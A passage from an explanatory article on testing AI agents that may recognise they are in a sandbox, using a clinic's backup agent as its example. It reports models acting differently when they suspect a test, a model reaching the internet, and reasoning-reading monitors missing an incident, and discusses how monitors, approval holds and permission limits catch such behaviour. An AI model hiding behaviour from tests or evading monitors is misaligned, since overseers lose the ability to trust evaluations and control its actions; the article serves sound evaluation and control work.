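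If this worked as well on the clinic's agent, suspicion would fall from 90 to about 26 per cent of runs, and the harmful rate in the sandbox would rise from 1.45 to about 7.5 per cent. That would be a useful warning, though still below 10 per cent. But Singh and Chaudhary measured how the models labelled the prompts, not how they behaved, and the two can differ widely, as they did with Mythos 5. Singh and Chaudhary also expect that rewriting prompts may work less well on the largest models, which rely more on the content of a situation than on its format.

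Pushing on activations can also have side effects. In the experiments by Heidari and colleagues, strong pushes made one model return empty replies. An agent that acts differently after a push may no longer suspect that it is in a sandbox, or it may be working badly. A sensible control is to push equally hard in a random direction and see whether behaviour changes as much.

Outside testers often have no access to a model's activations. Apollo Research (2026) argues that they need this access, because a model capable of deception could otherwise look harmless in tests and act differently in use. Existing probes failed to find the § sign, which suggests that access won't be enough until the tools improve.

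### Comparisons instead of rates

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues estimated how much each of 12 features of a test environment multiplied the odds of unauthorised behaviour, rather than relying on absolute rates. They varied the features independently in 11 environments, over more than 600,000 runs with 23 models. The features included whether the model's goal conflicted with its users' and whether humans would review its actions. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict over goals, telling it to avoid actions that people would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act.

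When the agent recognises the sandbox, a comparison like this can transfer to deployment better than a rate can. Suppose suspicion divides the odds of harm by 20, with or without a warning in the agent's instructions. If the warning halves the odds in a sandbox where the agent is always suspicious, it will also halve them on the real servers, even though the owners don't know the real rate with or without the warning. This assumes that suspicion doesn't change the warning's effect on the odds. If the agent follows warnings only when it is suspicious, the warning will have no effect on real servers where the agent isn't suspicious.

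### Learning from real use

Records of real use show how the agent acts in real situations, whether or not it believes they are real. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training, for signs that a model had reached the internet. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million for closer review by a Claude model, which found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Anthropic's earlier search had missed a whole set of transcripts. Such searches find harm only after it has happened.

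The clinic's owners could instead record attempts on the real servers by holding any command that stops a backup or deletes a file until a person approves it. The backup stays safe, and every held command is evidence about the agent's policy in deployment. The record covers only the situations that have come up, and even after 300 nights without an attempt, the agent could still make one on about 1 per cent of nights. The agent may also start to suspect a test if its commands keep getting held.

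Whoever reviews the agent's commands should check what the commands would do and not rely on the agent's reasons for them. Anthropic found that monitors designed to read the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Its newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably.

The owners can remove the agent's permission to take actions that have no legitimate use, such as stopping the backup program or deleting a volume, so that its policy on those actions no longer matters. They can then test each remaining action by setting it themselves, along with combinations that might compete for memory or disk space. If none of them can make the backup fail, the backup is safe whether or not the agent thinks it is in a sandbox. This result still depends on the copy having every causal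 arrow that the real servers have, but it no longer depends on the agent behaving the same way in both.
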